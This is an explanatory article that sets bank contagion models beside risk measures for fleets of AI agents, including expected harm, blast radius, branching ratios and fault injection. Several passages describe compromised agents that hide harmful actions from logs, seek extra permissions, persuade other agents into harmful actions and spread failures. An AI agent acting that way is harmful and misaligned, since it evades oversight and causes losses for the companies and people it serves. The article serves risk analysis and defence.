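# Measuring exposure and loss when failures spread among AI agents

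## How bank contagion models define exposure, default and loss

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. It may query a database, send an email, run code or place an order, and it often works from material that another agent produced. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company where one agent processes new hires, another sets up their computer access and a third puts them on the payroll. If the payroll agent takes the salary from the hiring agent's record, it relies on the hiring agent, and that link is a dependency. Agents also depend on models, tools, data sources and services. If all three agents run on the same commercial model, they have a shared dependency, and an outage at the supplier stops all of them at once.

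Failures spread along these links. Suppose the hiring agent records a salary of 95,000 as 59,000. The payroll agent then underpays the new employee, even though it made no mistake itself. Reid and colleagues, writing for Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, describe six ways groups of agents fail. In one, unreliable output passes from agent to agent. In another, agents confirm each other's errors when they should be checking them. They don't estimate how much damage these failures do, because the impact depends too heavily on the particular deployment.

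Economists have tried for more than two decades to calculate how much one bank's failure harms other banks. Their models of financial contagion use three quantities: what each bank has lent to the others, which banks fail, and how much the creditors of a failed bank get back. Whether a similar calculation is possible for AI agents depends on what could replace these quantities.

### Clearing a network of debts

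An exposure is the most that one party can lose if another fails. Between banks, it is the size of the debt. If bank B has lent bank A 100, B's exposure to A is 100.

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each bank in a network pays when some cannot pay in full. This is difficult because the payments can depend on each other in a circle. What B can pay depends on what it receives from A, but A may be waiting for money from C, and C for money from B.

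The model's inputs are a liabilities matrix L and each bank's outside assets eᵢ. The entry Lᵢⱼ is the amount bank i owes bank j, and eᵢ is everything bank i holds except claims on other banks in the network. Bank i's total debt dᵢ is the sum of row i of L, and Πᵢⱼ = Lᵢⱼ / dᵢ is the share of that debt owed to bank j.

Eisenberg and Noe then impose some rules taken from ordinary bankruptcy. Under limited liability, no bank pays out more than it has. A bank that cannot cover its debts hands over everything, so its owners keep nothing until its creditors have their money in full. It also pays its creditors in proportion to their claims: a creditor with 30% of the claims receives 30% of the payments. Together these rules give one equation for the payment pᵢ that each bank makes:

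pᵢ = min( dᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ Πⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Bank i pays its debt in full or, if it has too little, pays everything it has, including what other banks have paid it. Payments that satisfy the equation for all banks at once are called clearing payments. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a set of clearing payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

They also supplied an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm starts with every bank paying in full and identifies those that still cannot meet their debts. It then recalculates what the other banks receive and repeats the check until no new bank defaults. The round in which a bank defaults shows whether it would have failed even if every other bank had paid (the first round) or failed because of other banks' defaults (any later round).

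Suppose three banks form a chain in which A owes B 100 and B owes C 100. A has outside assets of 100 and B has outside assets of 20. C has no debts, and its only asset is its claim on B. If A and B pay in full, B's owners keep 20. That 20 is B's equity, its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before any creditor does.

Now A's outside assets fall from 100 to 60. A pays B 60 and defaults. B has 60 + 20 = 80, less than the 100 it owes, so B pays all 80 to C and defaults too. C is short 20, and B's owners have lost their 20. The two losses add up to 40, the amount by which A's assets fell.

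In the Eisenberg–Noe model, the total equity of all banks equals their total outside assets, because each payment between two banks is subtracted from one bank's equity and added to the other's. If outside assets fall by 40, total equity falls by 40, and the pattern of debts affects only which banks bear the loss. Every loss in the model is therefore a conserved loss, meaning one that the network passes on or divides without changing its total.

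The total is still easy to get wrong. A failed to pay B 40, and B failed to pay C 20. Adding the missed payments gives 60, and adding A's own loss as well gives 100. Both figures count the same money more than once, because the 20 that C lacks is part of the 40 that B never received. The correct total counts only the losses that B's owners and C finally bear.

B fails in this example because its claim on A is five times its equity. Real banks also hold claims about that large relative to their equity, though they usually spread them over many borrowers. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, found that at the end of 2006 the median bank's claims on other banks exceeded its equity in five of eight developed countries, and that many European banks had such claims worth five times their capital or more.

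The model is deliberately simple. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), a review of the field, points out that the model leaves out multiple contracts between the same two banks, creditors who rank ahead of others, debts that fall due at different times, and the cost of bankruptcy.

### When default itself destroys value

A failing bank loses money when it calls in loans early, sells assets to buyers who know it must sell, and pays administrators and lawyers. *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network* (Rogers and Veraart, 2013) adds these costs to the clearing calculation, but only for banks that default. A defaulting bank recovers only a fixed fraction of its outside assets and a fixed fraction of what other banks pay it, and it can pay its creditors no more than that.

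If both fractions are one half in the same chain, default destroys 30 of A's 60 and B receives the other 30. B then has 50, so its default destroys 25 and C receives the other 25.

| | No default costs | Half of a defaulter's assets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| A pays B | 60 | 30 |
| B pays C | 80 | 25 |
| Lost equity of B's owners | 20 | 20 |
| C's shortfall | 20 | 75 |
| **Combined loss of B and C** | **40** | **95** |
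| Fall in A's outside assets | 40 | 40 |
| Destroyed in A's default | 0 | 30 |
| Destroyed in B's default | 0 | 25 |

The total has risen from 40 to 95, and the last three rows account for the whole increase. The network still neither creates nor absorbs losses on its own. The two defaults cost 55 in total, and an accountant could in principle find those costs at each bank.

The example also shows why "rescue" appears in the title. If B and C had each put 20 into A before the debts fell due, A would have paid in full and nobody would have defaulted. B and C would have lost 40 in total instead of 95.

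With default costs, more than one set of payments can be consistent with the same debts and assets. Suppose two banks owe each other 100 and each has outside assets of 10. If both pay in full, each has 110 and can pay its debt of 100. But payments of 10 are also consistent: each bank then has 20, cannot pay 100, defaults, loses half of the 20 to default costs and pays the remaining 10. The total loss is therefore either zero or the whole of both banks' outside assets, depending on the solution. Without default costs, only the first solution exists. An analyst who reports a single loss figure for such a network has to state which solution it belongs to.

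### Distress before default

In both of these models, a lender loses nothing until its borrower defaults. In practice, lenders value a claim on a bank that has lost half its capital less than a claim on a healthy one, even while the payments keep arriving. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure in which losses spread to lenders before the borrower defaults.

DebtRank works with fractions of equity. For a borrower i and a lender j, the impact of i on j is

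Wᵢⱼ = min( 1 , Aⱼᵢ / Eⱼ )

where Aⱼᵢ is the amount that j has invested in i, and Eⱼ is j's capital. Every bank has a distress level between 0 (untouched) and 1 (default). When a bank becomes distressed, it raises the level of each of its lenders by its own level times its impact on that lender.

Suppose bank X has lost half its equity, so its distress is 0.5. Bank Y has capital of 50 and has lent X 10, so X's impact on Y is 10/50 = 0.2, and Y's distress rises to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Bank Z has capital of 60 and has lent Y 30, so Y's impact on Z is 30/60 = 0.5, and Z's distress rises to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. No bank has defaulted, so in the Eisenberg–Noe model only X's owners would have lost anything.

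So far the calculation has produced only ratios, so the distress levels would be the same if Y's loan and capital were both in euros and Z's were both in yen. In the last step, Battiston and colleagues account for economic value by weighting each bank's distress by its share of all lending in the network. Y accounts for 10 of the 40 lent and Z for 30, so the DebtRank of X's distress is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 6% of the network's economic value. Only these weights need an exchange rate. A common unit, one measure in which all losses can be added, is therefore needed to calculate the total but not to trace which banks are in distress and how badly.

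DebtRank is more realistic, but it does not conserve losses. Suppose a bank with equity of 20 has borrowed 100 from a lender with capital of 200, and the bank then loses 10. It is still solvent, so in the clearing model the lender gets its 100 back. Under DebtRank, the borrower has lost half its equity, so the lender writes off half the loan, a loss of 50. The total loss is now 60, even though there are no bankruptcy costs. The extra 50 comes entirely from the rule for how lenders value their claims. That rule is somewhat plausible for claims that a lender must revalue at market prices in a panic, but it looks much too harsh for a loan that the lender holds to maturity and the borrower repays.

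Loops in the network make the double-counting problem worse. If two banks have lent to each other, distress can pass back and forth between them indefinitely, and the same initial loss is counted again on each pass. Battiston and colleagues prevented this by letting each bank pass on distress only once. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in a later paper whose title also begins *DebtRank*, showed that this rule is too strict, because a bank that first takes a small loss and later a large one never passes on the large one.

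A corrected rule, derived from bank balance sheets, has each bank pass on every new loss but never the same loss twice. On data for 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013, it gave losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as those from the original rule. A simple test, which also uses only ratios, shows whether a shock dies out. It uses a matrix in which each entry is the amount one bank has lent another, divided by the lender's equity. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which a shock grows from one round to the next. If it is below one, successive losses shrink. If it is above one, at least one bank defaults, however small the first shock.

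### Where the inputs come from

In principle, each input has a legal or accounting source. Loan contracts fix the exposures, and audited accounts supply outside assets and equity. Insolvency law determines when a bank has failed, which creditors are paid first and how they share what is left. It therefore largely determines the recovery rate, which is the share of an exposure that creditors get back. Loss given default is one minus the recovery rate. In the first version of the chain, A's creditors recover 60% and B's recover 80%, and both rates are calculated rather than assumed.

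In practice, researchers simplify in different ways. For Eisenberg and Noe, a bank defaults when it cannot pay in full. Bardoscia and colleagues count a bank as failed when its equity reaches zero, which they acknowledge is a proxy for actual default. Many studies also assume a recovery rate instead of calculating it as the clearing model does, and both versions of DebtRank set the rate at zero in the short run. With zero recovery in the chain of A, B and C, B's owners lose 20 and C loses the full 100, for a total of 120. The same two debts can therefore produce a loss of 40, 95 or 120, depending only on how much creditors recover.

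Upper's review found that researchers had rarely checked their assumptions against the law of the country they were studying. None of the studies he covered gave any detail on whether lenders to a failed bank share losses equally. Most also assumed that ordinary depositors rank ahead of other banks. German supervisors told him that this was true of only some interbank loans. Where it is false, the simulations overstate contagion.

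Data on exposures are often missing too. Banks arrange most loans to each other privately, and supervisors in many countries see only each bank's total lending and borrowing, not which banks are on the other side. *Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2014) used the German central bank's register of large loans, a rare case in which this information was available. For the second quarter of 2003, the register showed 1,779 active banks with 855 billion euros of loans to each other. Only 0.59% of the possible links between pairs of banks existed.

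The paper then sets this information aside and reconstructs the network in two ways, using only each bank's total lending and borrowing. The usual method, maximum entropy, spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow, and it produced a network with 92.8% of all possible links. The paper's own method uses as few links as possible, and it produced a network with 0.11%. Both networks matched the totals, but neither looked much like the real one. The sparse network kept more of the real network's features, such as the small group of large banks through which most lending passes.

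They ran the same stress test on each network. They lowered the capital of all banks slightly, let one bank fail, and counted how many others fell below a regulatory capital ratio of 6%. They repeated this for every bank. Contagion was lower in the evenly spread network than in the real one, and almost always higher in the concentrated network, so they recommend using the two as lower and upper bounds. In the real network, most single failures brought down no other bank, but the worst brought down more than 1,200, or about 70% of the system.

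Anand and colleagues had the true exposures but did not observe what creditors would recover. They ran the test over a range of values for loss given default, and the damage rose steeply once that loss passed about 30%. In separate runs, they used the Eisenberg–Noe calculation and added a default cost, raised in steps from zero to 35% of a failed bank's debts.

Battiston and colleagues had less data. They studied the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes between 2007 and 2010, but the loans among those institutions were confidential, so they used shareholdings instead. They capped the impact of any one institution on another at 0.2 at the outset, a figure from Brazil, the only country with published data of this kind. Under these assumptions, the average institution's DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. They urge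 caution about these results because the shareholdings stand in for a loan network they could not observe.

Nobody has been able to check the simulated cascades against a real one. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 came close. Either this channel of contagion is weak or governments have always stepped in before it could operate, and the historical record does not show which. The bank models are useful for comparison because they define precisely what one would have to measure, but the actual measurements are patchier than the equations suggest.

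### What the calculation rests on

A loan missing from the German network data is still recorded in both banks' books, so any estimate of it has to agree with the totals they report. The exposure also has a ceiling, since the lender cannot lose more than it lent. Default has a stated condition, so two analysts with the same accounts would identify the same failed banks. The recovery rate then determines how much of the exposure is lost. All amounts are in money, so they can be added without first choosing how to convert between different units. In the clearing models, the total changes only through costs that someone can name and look for. These properties also let a bank price the risk of a single loan in advance, using the expected-loss formula that Nagaraj and Lee (2026) recast for AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*.

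In the equivalent example for AI agents, a wrong figure takes the place of the debt. An agent misreads a supplier's price of 100 as 120 and saves the wrong price in a shared file, and five other agents copy it. One uses it in a purchase order and another in a quotation to a customer. Two put it in internal reports that nobody opens. The fifth checks it against the price list and corrects it to 100.

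No contract fixes what any of the five stands to lose. The error is 20 in every copy, but its cost depends on how many units the company orders and whether the customer goes elsewhere. Someone also has to define the failure event that would take the place of default. It could be any wrong price, or only one that leads to an action. The law required B to pass on everything it had, but no rule requires an agent to repeat what it reads, so only experiments can show how often a wrong figure passes from one agent to the next.

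The most important difference is that agents copy an error in full rather than dividing it among themselves. Bank losses are divided, so when B's owners absorbed 20 of A's loss, C lost 20 less. The first agent keeps its wrong figure when five others copy it, and when the fifth corrects the price, the other four still have the wrong figure. This is a non-conserved loss, meaning that its total can grow or shrink as it spreads. Here the total rises from one wrong figure to six, then falls to five.

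For agents, the realized loss is the harm that reaches people or organizations outside the network, not the errors that agents pass to one another. Here it is the overpayment on the order, plus the profit on the lost sale if the customer leaves. Even a perfect count of wrong figures would not measure this loss. If two of the agents had entered the price in the same purchase order, the company would still have overpaid only once.

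## Federal Reserve researchers' translation of credit-risk terms to AI agents

Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board of Governors. Their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start from a single loan, rather than from a network of debts as Eisenberg and Noe did. They replace each term in the loan's expected-loss formula with a term for a single agent, then ask what happens when many agents interact.

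### The loan formula and its counterpart

A bank's expected loss on a loan is

EL = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a set period. LGD, or loss given default, is one minus the recovery rate. EAD, or exposure at default, is the amount the borrower will owe at default. For a loan of $1,000,000 with a 2% chance of default and a recovery rate of 60%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $8,000. EAD can be larger than today's debt because a company in trouble may draw on unused credit lines, so banks count part of each unused line as exposure.

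The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes an approach that lets banks meeting certain conditions supply their own estimates of the main drivers of credit risk. Expected loss is a routine cost that banks cover through interest rates and provisions. The Basel II text, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), requires banks on this approach to compare their provisions with their total expected losses.

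For agents, Nagaraj and Lee propose

EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

where EH is expected harm, PHA the probability of a harmful action, SGH the severity given harm, and BR the blast radius. The formula applies to one episode, such as a customer session, in which the agent takes up to T steps that could do harm. A harmful action takes the place of default as the failure event. The Basel rules define default for this formula, but each company that deploys an agent has to decide for itself which kinds of harm to count.

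If h is the probability of a harmful action at each step, then

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)^T

because (1 − h)^T is the chance that all T steps pass without harm. With h = 0.004, PHA is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps raises PHA "super-linearly", meaning that it more than doubles. Their own formula gives the opposite. Twice 4.7% is 9.4%, slightly more than the 9.2% at 24 steps, because an episode that goes wrong in both halves still counts only once. An inequality they prove in chapter 3, for a version of the model in continuous time, has the same implication. The claim could still be true of real agents if long sessions gave attackers more chances to plant instructions and h rose along the way, but the formula holds h constant.

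The error is small at low values of h, but it points to a larger difference between agents and borrowers. An agent can do harm several times in one session, whereas a borrower defaults on a loan only once. In the simulation, an attack raises h to 0.18. Doubling the attack from 12 to 24 steps then raises PHA only from 91% to 99%, but it doubles the expected number of harmful actions from 2.2 to 4.3. A calculation based only on whether any harm occurred misses more than half of the harmful actions expected in a 12-step attack. Chapter 3 adds a correction factor for this.

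Severity has two parts:

SGH = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

The recoverability ψ is the probability that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the probability that they can then repair it. Suppose an agent pays $10,000 to the wrong supplier. If the company notices 90% of such errors in time, and the bank can then return the money in 80% of those cases, ψ is 0.72 and the expected loss is $2,800.

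ψ stands in for the recovery rate, but the two behave differently. A creditor with a recovery rate of 72% gets back 72 cents of each dollar. With ψ = 0.72, the company gets everything back 72% of the time and nothing the other 28%. The averages agree, but a company that sets aside $2,800 for the mistake will lose $10,000 in more than one case in four. Multiplying by 1 − ψ is therefore safe for calculating average harm and misleading for calculating bad outcomes, which matter more in the rest of the paper.

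The blast radius replaces the amount owed. It covers the records, accounts, systems or money that a harmful action can reach, including through permissions the agent holds but rarely uses. An agent that normally opens one customer's file may have credentials for the whole database, much as a borrower may have an unused credit line. LGD is a fraction, so multiplying it by an exposure in dollars gives a loss in dollars. But if the blast radius is a number of records, magnitude has to mean harm per record. In the simulation, the blast radius is a plain multiplier, which avoids this problem. Unlike a debt, a blast radius does not cap the loss, because it limits which records can leak but not how much harm each leak causes.

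### Why the factors worsen together

An attacker who takes control of an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the logs and looks for extra permissions, so all three factors worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk, a term from counterparty credit risk, where exposure to a trading partner can grow as that partner weakens.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An agent handles payments, and one session in ten comes under attack.

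| | Ordinary session | Attacked session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 90% | 10% | |
| Chance of a wrong payment | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Share not recovered | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| Amount within reach | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,400 |
| **Expected loss** | **$2** | **$2,000** | **$202** |

Multiplying the three averages in the last column gives 0.059 × 0.26 × $1,400, or about $21, but the true average loss is $202. The product is too low because the averages for recovery and reach come mostly from ordinary sessions, while 85% of wrong payments happen in attacked sessions.

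Making each factor depend on the ones before it can avoid the error. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, does this with a *risk* formula that builds on one by Srivastava and Sah. It multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability of harm given that failure, and the average severity given both. In the example, the average loss per wrong payment is $3,420, and 5.9% of that is again $202. Separating failure from harm is also useful because some failures do no harm, like the wrong prices in reports that nobody opened. *R-BED* also allows for harm without a technical failure, which can come from misuse or from intended behaviour.

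Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes, each 12 steps long, of a customer-service agent that can move money. They chose all the parameters themselves rather than estimating them from data. In the 3% of episodes with an attack, h for financial harm rises from 0.004 to 0.18, ψ falls from 0.85 to 0.25, and the blast radius is 2.5 times as large. The simulation also includes rare, irreversible transfers to outside accounts, with a median size of $80,000.

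The expected financial loss was $1,775 per episode, compared with $838 when the factors were treated as independent. One episode in a thousand lost $373,084 or more, about 210 times the average. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

The direction of these results followed from the authors' assumption that attacks worsen everything at once. The simulation shows roughly how large the mistake could be under one set of assumptions. Accidents may follow another pattern. An agent that misreads a supplier's price does nothing to hide the error, so the chance of detecting it might be the same as usual. A bad model update is closer to an attack, since it could produce many errors at once and overwhelm the people who check them. An analyst would have to measure the correlation separately for each cause.

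### Many agents on one model

The researchers then calculated how much money per agent would cover losses in 99% of cases, counting only financial losses that can be recovered. The amount was $2,245 for a single agent. It fell to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, because bad episodes at some agents coincided with good ones at others. When all 256 agents shared a model, it was $782 per agent, about five times the amount for the independent fleet.

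In Nagaraj and Lee's results, going from one agent to 256 removed 93% of the buffer in the independent fleet and 65% in the fleet with a shared model. Sharing a model made pooling much less effective but did not eliminate its benefit. Nagaraj and Lee describe the fleet with a shared model as earning essentially no credit for diversification, which is more extreme than their figures support.

Chapter 2 makes the argument more clearly. Suppose each agent's own mistakes cause average harm of 0.15 per episode, and in 3% of episodes a fault in the shared model adds harm of 1 at every agent. Average harm per agent is then 0.18. In a very large fleet the individual mistakes even out, so harm per agent is about 0.15 in episodes without the shared fault and 1.15 in episodes with it. The authors measure risk by expected shortfall, which here is the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes. Three-fifths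 of those episodes contain the shared fault, so expected shortfall is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75. Adding more agents cannot lower it, but removing the shared fault would lower it to 0.15.

This result depends on very little beyond a fault that affects all the agents at once. The theorem does not establish how often such a fault occurs or how many agents it actually affects.

### Reach and the branching ratio

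A shared dependency harms many agents at once without any failure passing between them. Nagaraj and Lee extend the blast radius in two ways to describe failures that do pass from one agent to another.

The researchers first give each agent a separate reach for each kind of harm, such as money lost or data exposed, and subtract what the agent's safeguards can contain. Both amounts depend on conditions. In their example, an agent has a reach of 1 and safeguards that can contain 1.5. In calm conditions, only 0.3 of the reach is active and the safeguards work fully, so exposure minus containment is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, and the agent is well protected. Under stress, the active reach rises to 2.2 and the safeguards work at 40%, so the result is 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6, and the agent is badly exposed even though its configuration hasn't changed.

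The fleet's figure is the sum over all agents. If two agents can reach the same database, the sum counts it twice, a mistake similar to adding up missed payments along a chain of banks. The sum also lets spare protection at one agent cancel a shortage at another. If one agent scores +1.6 and another −1.6, the fleet scores zero, although backups of the second agent's files don't protect the first agent's. An analyst would do better to list the shared targets and keep each agent's shortfall separate.

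The second extension is the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises:

β = c × q

Here c is the average number of agents that one agent can reach, and q is the chance that a compromise spreads to any given one of them. If each agent can reach four others and q is 0.2, β is 0.8. One compromise then leads on average to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of five agents including the first. If each of them did the same harm, the expected harm would be five times that of a single agent.

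Above β = 1, an outbreak can take over a large part of the fleet. In the researchers' model, an outbreak that takes off reaches a share S of the fleet that satisfies S = 1 − e^(−βS), which gives 80% at β = 2. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups limits an outbreak from a single starting point to 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who starts one in every group still reaches 80%. The threshold works like the eigenvalue test for DebtRank, in which a shock dies out if the value is below one.

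These formulas treat the links between agents as random. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on this assumption, and that a few highly connected agents would raise the branching ratio. A company whose agents all take instructions from one coordinating agent could therefore face an outbreak that no one would predict from the average number of links.

A compromised agent may also send another agent a message that persuades it to take a harmful action. The researchers give this route its own branching ratio and add it to the technical one. A fleet with 0.8 on the technical route and 0.4 on the persuasion route has a total of 1.2, enough for an outbreak that reaches 31% of the agents. Adding the ratios assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem by both routes. If it can only pass on the persuasive message, only the larger ratio counts, and at 0.8 the same fleet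 stays below the outbreak threshold of 1.

In the analysis above, an agent is either compromised or not, so q can serve as a transmission coefficient only for such failures. Another part of chapter 2 treats harm as a matter of degree. There, each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), so harm doubles at λ = 0.5. The authors also show that if λ rises under stress, agents that run on entirely different models can still fail together. They call the rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has yet tested.

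### The argument that agents have no equivalent of capital

Capital absorbs losses beyond what a bank expects, as B's equity of 20 did in the chain of three banks. Basel rules require enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst 0.1% of outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can absorb unexpected losses for AI agents.

Part of their case is that the harms an AI agent causes have no common unit. A single session may leak a password, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule. Capital and loan losses are both measured in money, so losses can be subtracted from capital. The authors see no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars, and write that setting one "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

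They also point out that safeguards cannot replace one another. A bank can use a spare $100 of capital against any loss, but extra reviewers cannot restore a deleted database, and backups cannot make leaked data secret again. The amount of harm a safeguard removes also depends on how much of it is already in place. In the simulation, more review lowered the 99th-percentile financial loss by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 per unit once most of the possible review was in place.

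The last reason they give is that money held in reserve can make up for a financial loss but cannot undo a leak or bring back an irrevocable payment.

The argument about irreversibility combines two questions, whether anyone can reverse an action and whether money can make up for its consequences. When a bank writes off a loan, the money is gone for good, but capital keeps the bank solvent. A company with $80,000 in reserve survives an irrevocable transfer of $80,000 in the same way. The argument therefore fails for the irreversible payments behind much of the paper's financial analysis. The paper's own buffers of $2,245, $153 and $782 show that capital has at least a partial counterpart where the harm is financial. The argument is much stronger for the patients in another of the paper's examples, where a group of agents helps decide who needs urgent medical care. It is partly right about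 leaked data, because money can compensate people but can't restore their privacy.

### A set of acceptable safeguards

Nagaraj and Lee calculate every combination of safeguards that would make an agent's remaining harm acceptable, rather than a single amount of capital. The idea comes from financial mathematics. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) examines which actions would make an unacceptably risky position acceptable, and at what cost. *Set-valued risk measures for conical market models* (2010) records a portfolio in "physical units", meaning how much of each asset it contains, without converting everything into one currency. This is useful when exchanging assets is costly. The risk measure is then a set of possible reserves instead of one amount.

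For agents, the set is

ρ(X) = { m : X(m) ∈ A }

X is the list of harms, with one entry for each kind, and X(m) is the harm that remains once a combination of safeguards, m, is in place. The company sets one limit for each kind of harm and a separate limit on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. The acceptance set, A, contains all outcomes within these limits.

In the simulation, the company could vary the amount of review and its ability to reverse actions. The acceptable limits were $2,500 for financial harm, 6 on an index of data exposure, 6 on an index of compliance breaches, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible catastrophe per episode. Of the combinations tested, 53% were acceptable, and 38% remained acceptable against an attacker 1.5 times as strong. Below a certain amount of review, no combination was acceptable, however much ability the company had to reverse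 actions.

This calculation measures each kind of harm in its own unit, so it needs no common one. A combination passes only if it meets every limit. To find the cheapest acceptable combination, the company needs a common unit for the cost of its safeguards, but that is much easier to agree on than the value of a leaked record. The method is less helpful when no combination passes. If one agent exceeds the data limit and another exceeds the financial limit, knowing that both fall outside the acceptable set does not show which is worse.

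### What depends on the assumption about review

The paper's boldest claim is that detecting and reversing harmful actions "cannot work" when the harm is irreversible, so only prevention works. This means making the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to make large transfers.

This is true of reversal by definition, but for review it is an assumption. Nagaraj and Lee state it openly in the part of chapter 1 that contains the proofs, where review has no effect on irreversible actions and only prevention reduces them.

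If each catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and catastrophes occur in 0.59% of episodes, the authors calculate that the average loss from them over the worst 1% of episodes is at least $29,708. Their simulation gives $147,979. Both figures are far above the $2,500 limit. Since review cannot affect these losses, no amount of review can bring the average loss within the limit.

The authors acknowledge that the result weakens if review can stop an irreversible action with probability q (a different q from the one in the branching ratio). The tail loss is then multiplied by 1 − q. On their simulated figure, review would have to catch a little over 98% of irreversible transfers to bring the average down to $2,500, and more if other financial losses also count towards the limit. That standard is demanding enough that it may well justify removing the permission, but the case for removing it then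 depends on how good reviewers are, which a test could measure.

The distinction between review and prevention also depends partly on naming. In the medical example, Nagaraj and Lee count compulsory human approval as prevention because the agent cannot complete the action itself. They count checks made afterwards as detection. Under their definitions, a second signature on a large payment would therefore be prevention, though many companies would call it review. Much of the practical advice is to check irreversible actions before they happen, which is sensible and can be justified without a theorem.

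Chapter 2 applies to fleets the same assumption that detection happens only after the irreversible action. The researchers find a minimum level of irreversible harm that no amount of detection can lower. Their simulation confirms this with an almost flat line, but the assumption guaranteed that result. The results on the shared fault, correlated factors and the branching ratio do not use the assumption, so they would still hold if it were false.

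### Where the value judgement goes

A company that doesn't convert leaked records into dollars still has to decide how much it cares about leaks, and it does so when it chooses a limit of 6 for data exposure instead of 3. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and say that value judgements belong in the acceptance set. They suggest that the finance department set the financial limit, the security or privacy office the data limit, and the compliance department its own, while a senior risk committee or the board decides on trade-offs between them. The financial papers they draw on have a similar arrangement. In *Set-valued risk measures for conical market models*, the acceptance set comes from a regulator.

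When the company looks for its cheapest acceptable safeguards, the result again implies a kind of exchange rate between data exposure and compliance breaches. In the authors' solved example, relaxing the data limit by one unit would save 0.48 units of safeguard cost, and relaxing the compliance limit by one would save 0.30. The company is paying 1.6 times as much to avoid the last unit of data exposure as to avoid the last unit of compliance breach. That ratio follows from the two limits and the cost of the safeguards, without anyone having chosen it. The authors recommend showing such figures to the risk committee.

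Anyone setting the limits must first make other judgements. An index of data exposure, for example, needs relative weights for a leaked password and a leaked address. *R-BED* does not claim that non-monetary harms can be priced, but keeping them separate still requires someone to decide where one kind of harm ends and the next begins.

The choice of statistic matters just as much. Nagaraj and Lee first applied the $2,500 limit to the 99th percentile of financial losses, and many combinations of safeguards passed. When they applied the same limit to the average of the worst 1%, none passed. The percentile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 1% of episodes are, so an $80,000 transfer that happens in one episode in 200 barely affects it. The average includes that transfer. With no safeguards, the 99th percentile is about $17,000 and the average of the worst 1% is about $166,000.

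A limit on catastrophes per episode can also look stricter than it is. A limit of one irreversible catastrophe per thousand episodes would allow 1,000 a year at a company that runs a million episodes a year. Even with the most review the simulation allowed, there would be about 660. The researchers conclude that a per-episode limit is not a meaningful safeguard at that scale.

Separate limits have two advantages over a single price. They make it clear who decided what, and they let a company rule something out completely, whereas with any finite price, large enough savings elsewhere can offset the harm. The drawback is that harm below a limit doesn't count in the calculation, so the cheapest acceptable system will tend to expose as much data as the limit allows, even if a slightly more expensive one would halve the exposure.

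### The missing measurements

Nagaraj and Lee repeatedly acknowledge that they have not solved calibration. Companies can obtain some of the inputs. They can read an agent's permissions from its configuration, and they can estimate c from the same records by checking which agents share tools or credentials. Drills could measure how often staff detect and repair a planted error, although a real attacker would also try to hide the error.

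The probabilities h and q are harder to estimate. Lenders can learn from past defaults because the causes change slowly. But harmful actions by agents are rare, a model update can change their frequency overnight, and attackers look for methods missing from the existing record. The researchers expect that a company may have seen at most one fault in a shared model. They recommend assuming a range of values for the probability of such a fault and testing how the results change.

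More incident reports alone would not show why many agents failed in the same week. The agents may share a faulty model, one may have compromised the others, or they may have copied each other's behaviour. Totals for the whole fleet look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A second model helps if the agents share a faulty one, but does little if they are copying each other. Nagaraj and Lee propose distinguishing the causes by deliberately changing which agents can send messages to which and comparing what happens.

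## Experiments that measure how errors pass between agents

Researchers can use fault injection, which means deliberately putting an error into one agent's work and tracking what the other agents do with it. Engineers use this method on many kinds of software because, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. With AI agents, researchers can use it to estimate the transmission coefficient, the amount of failure that appears at a receiving agent for each unit of failure at the agent it relies on.

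*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can inject a fault by altering messages between agents, calls to the underlying model or calls to outside tools. The tool records matching runs with and without the fault, but users have to compare the records themselves. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison with a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) and used the results to calculate coefficients.

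### Two runs of the same question

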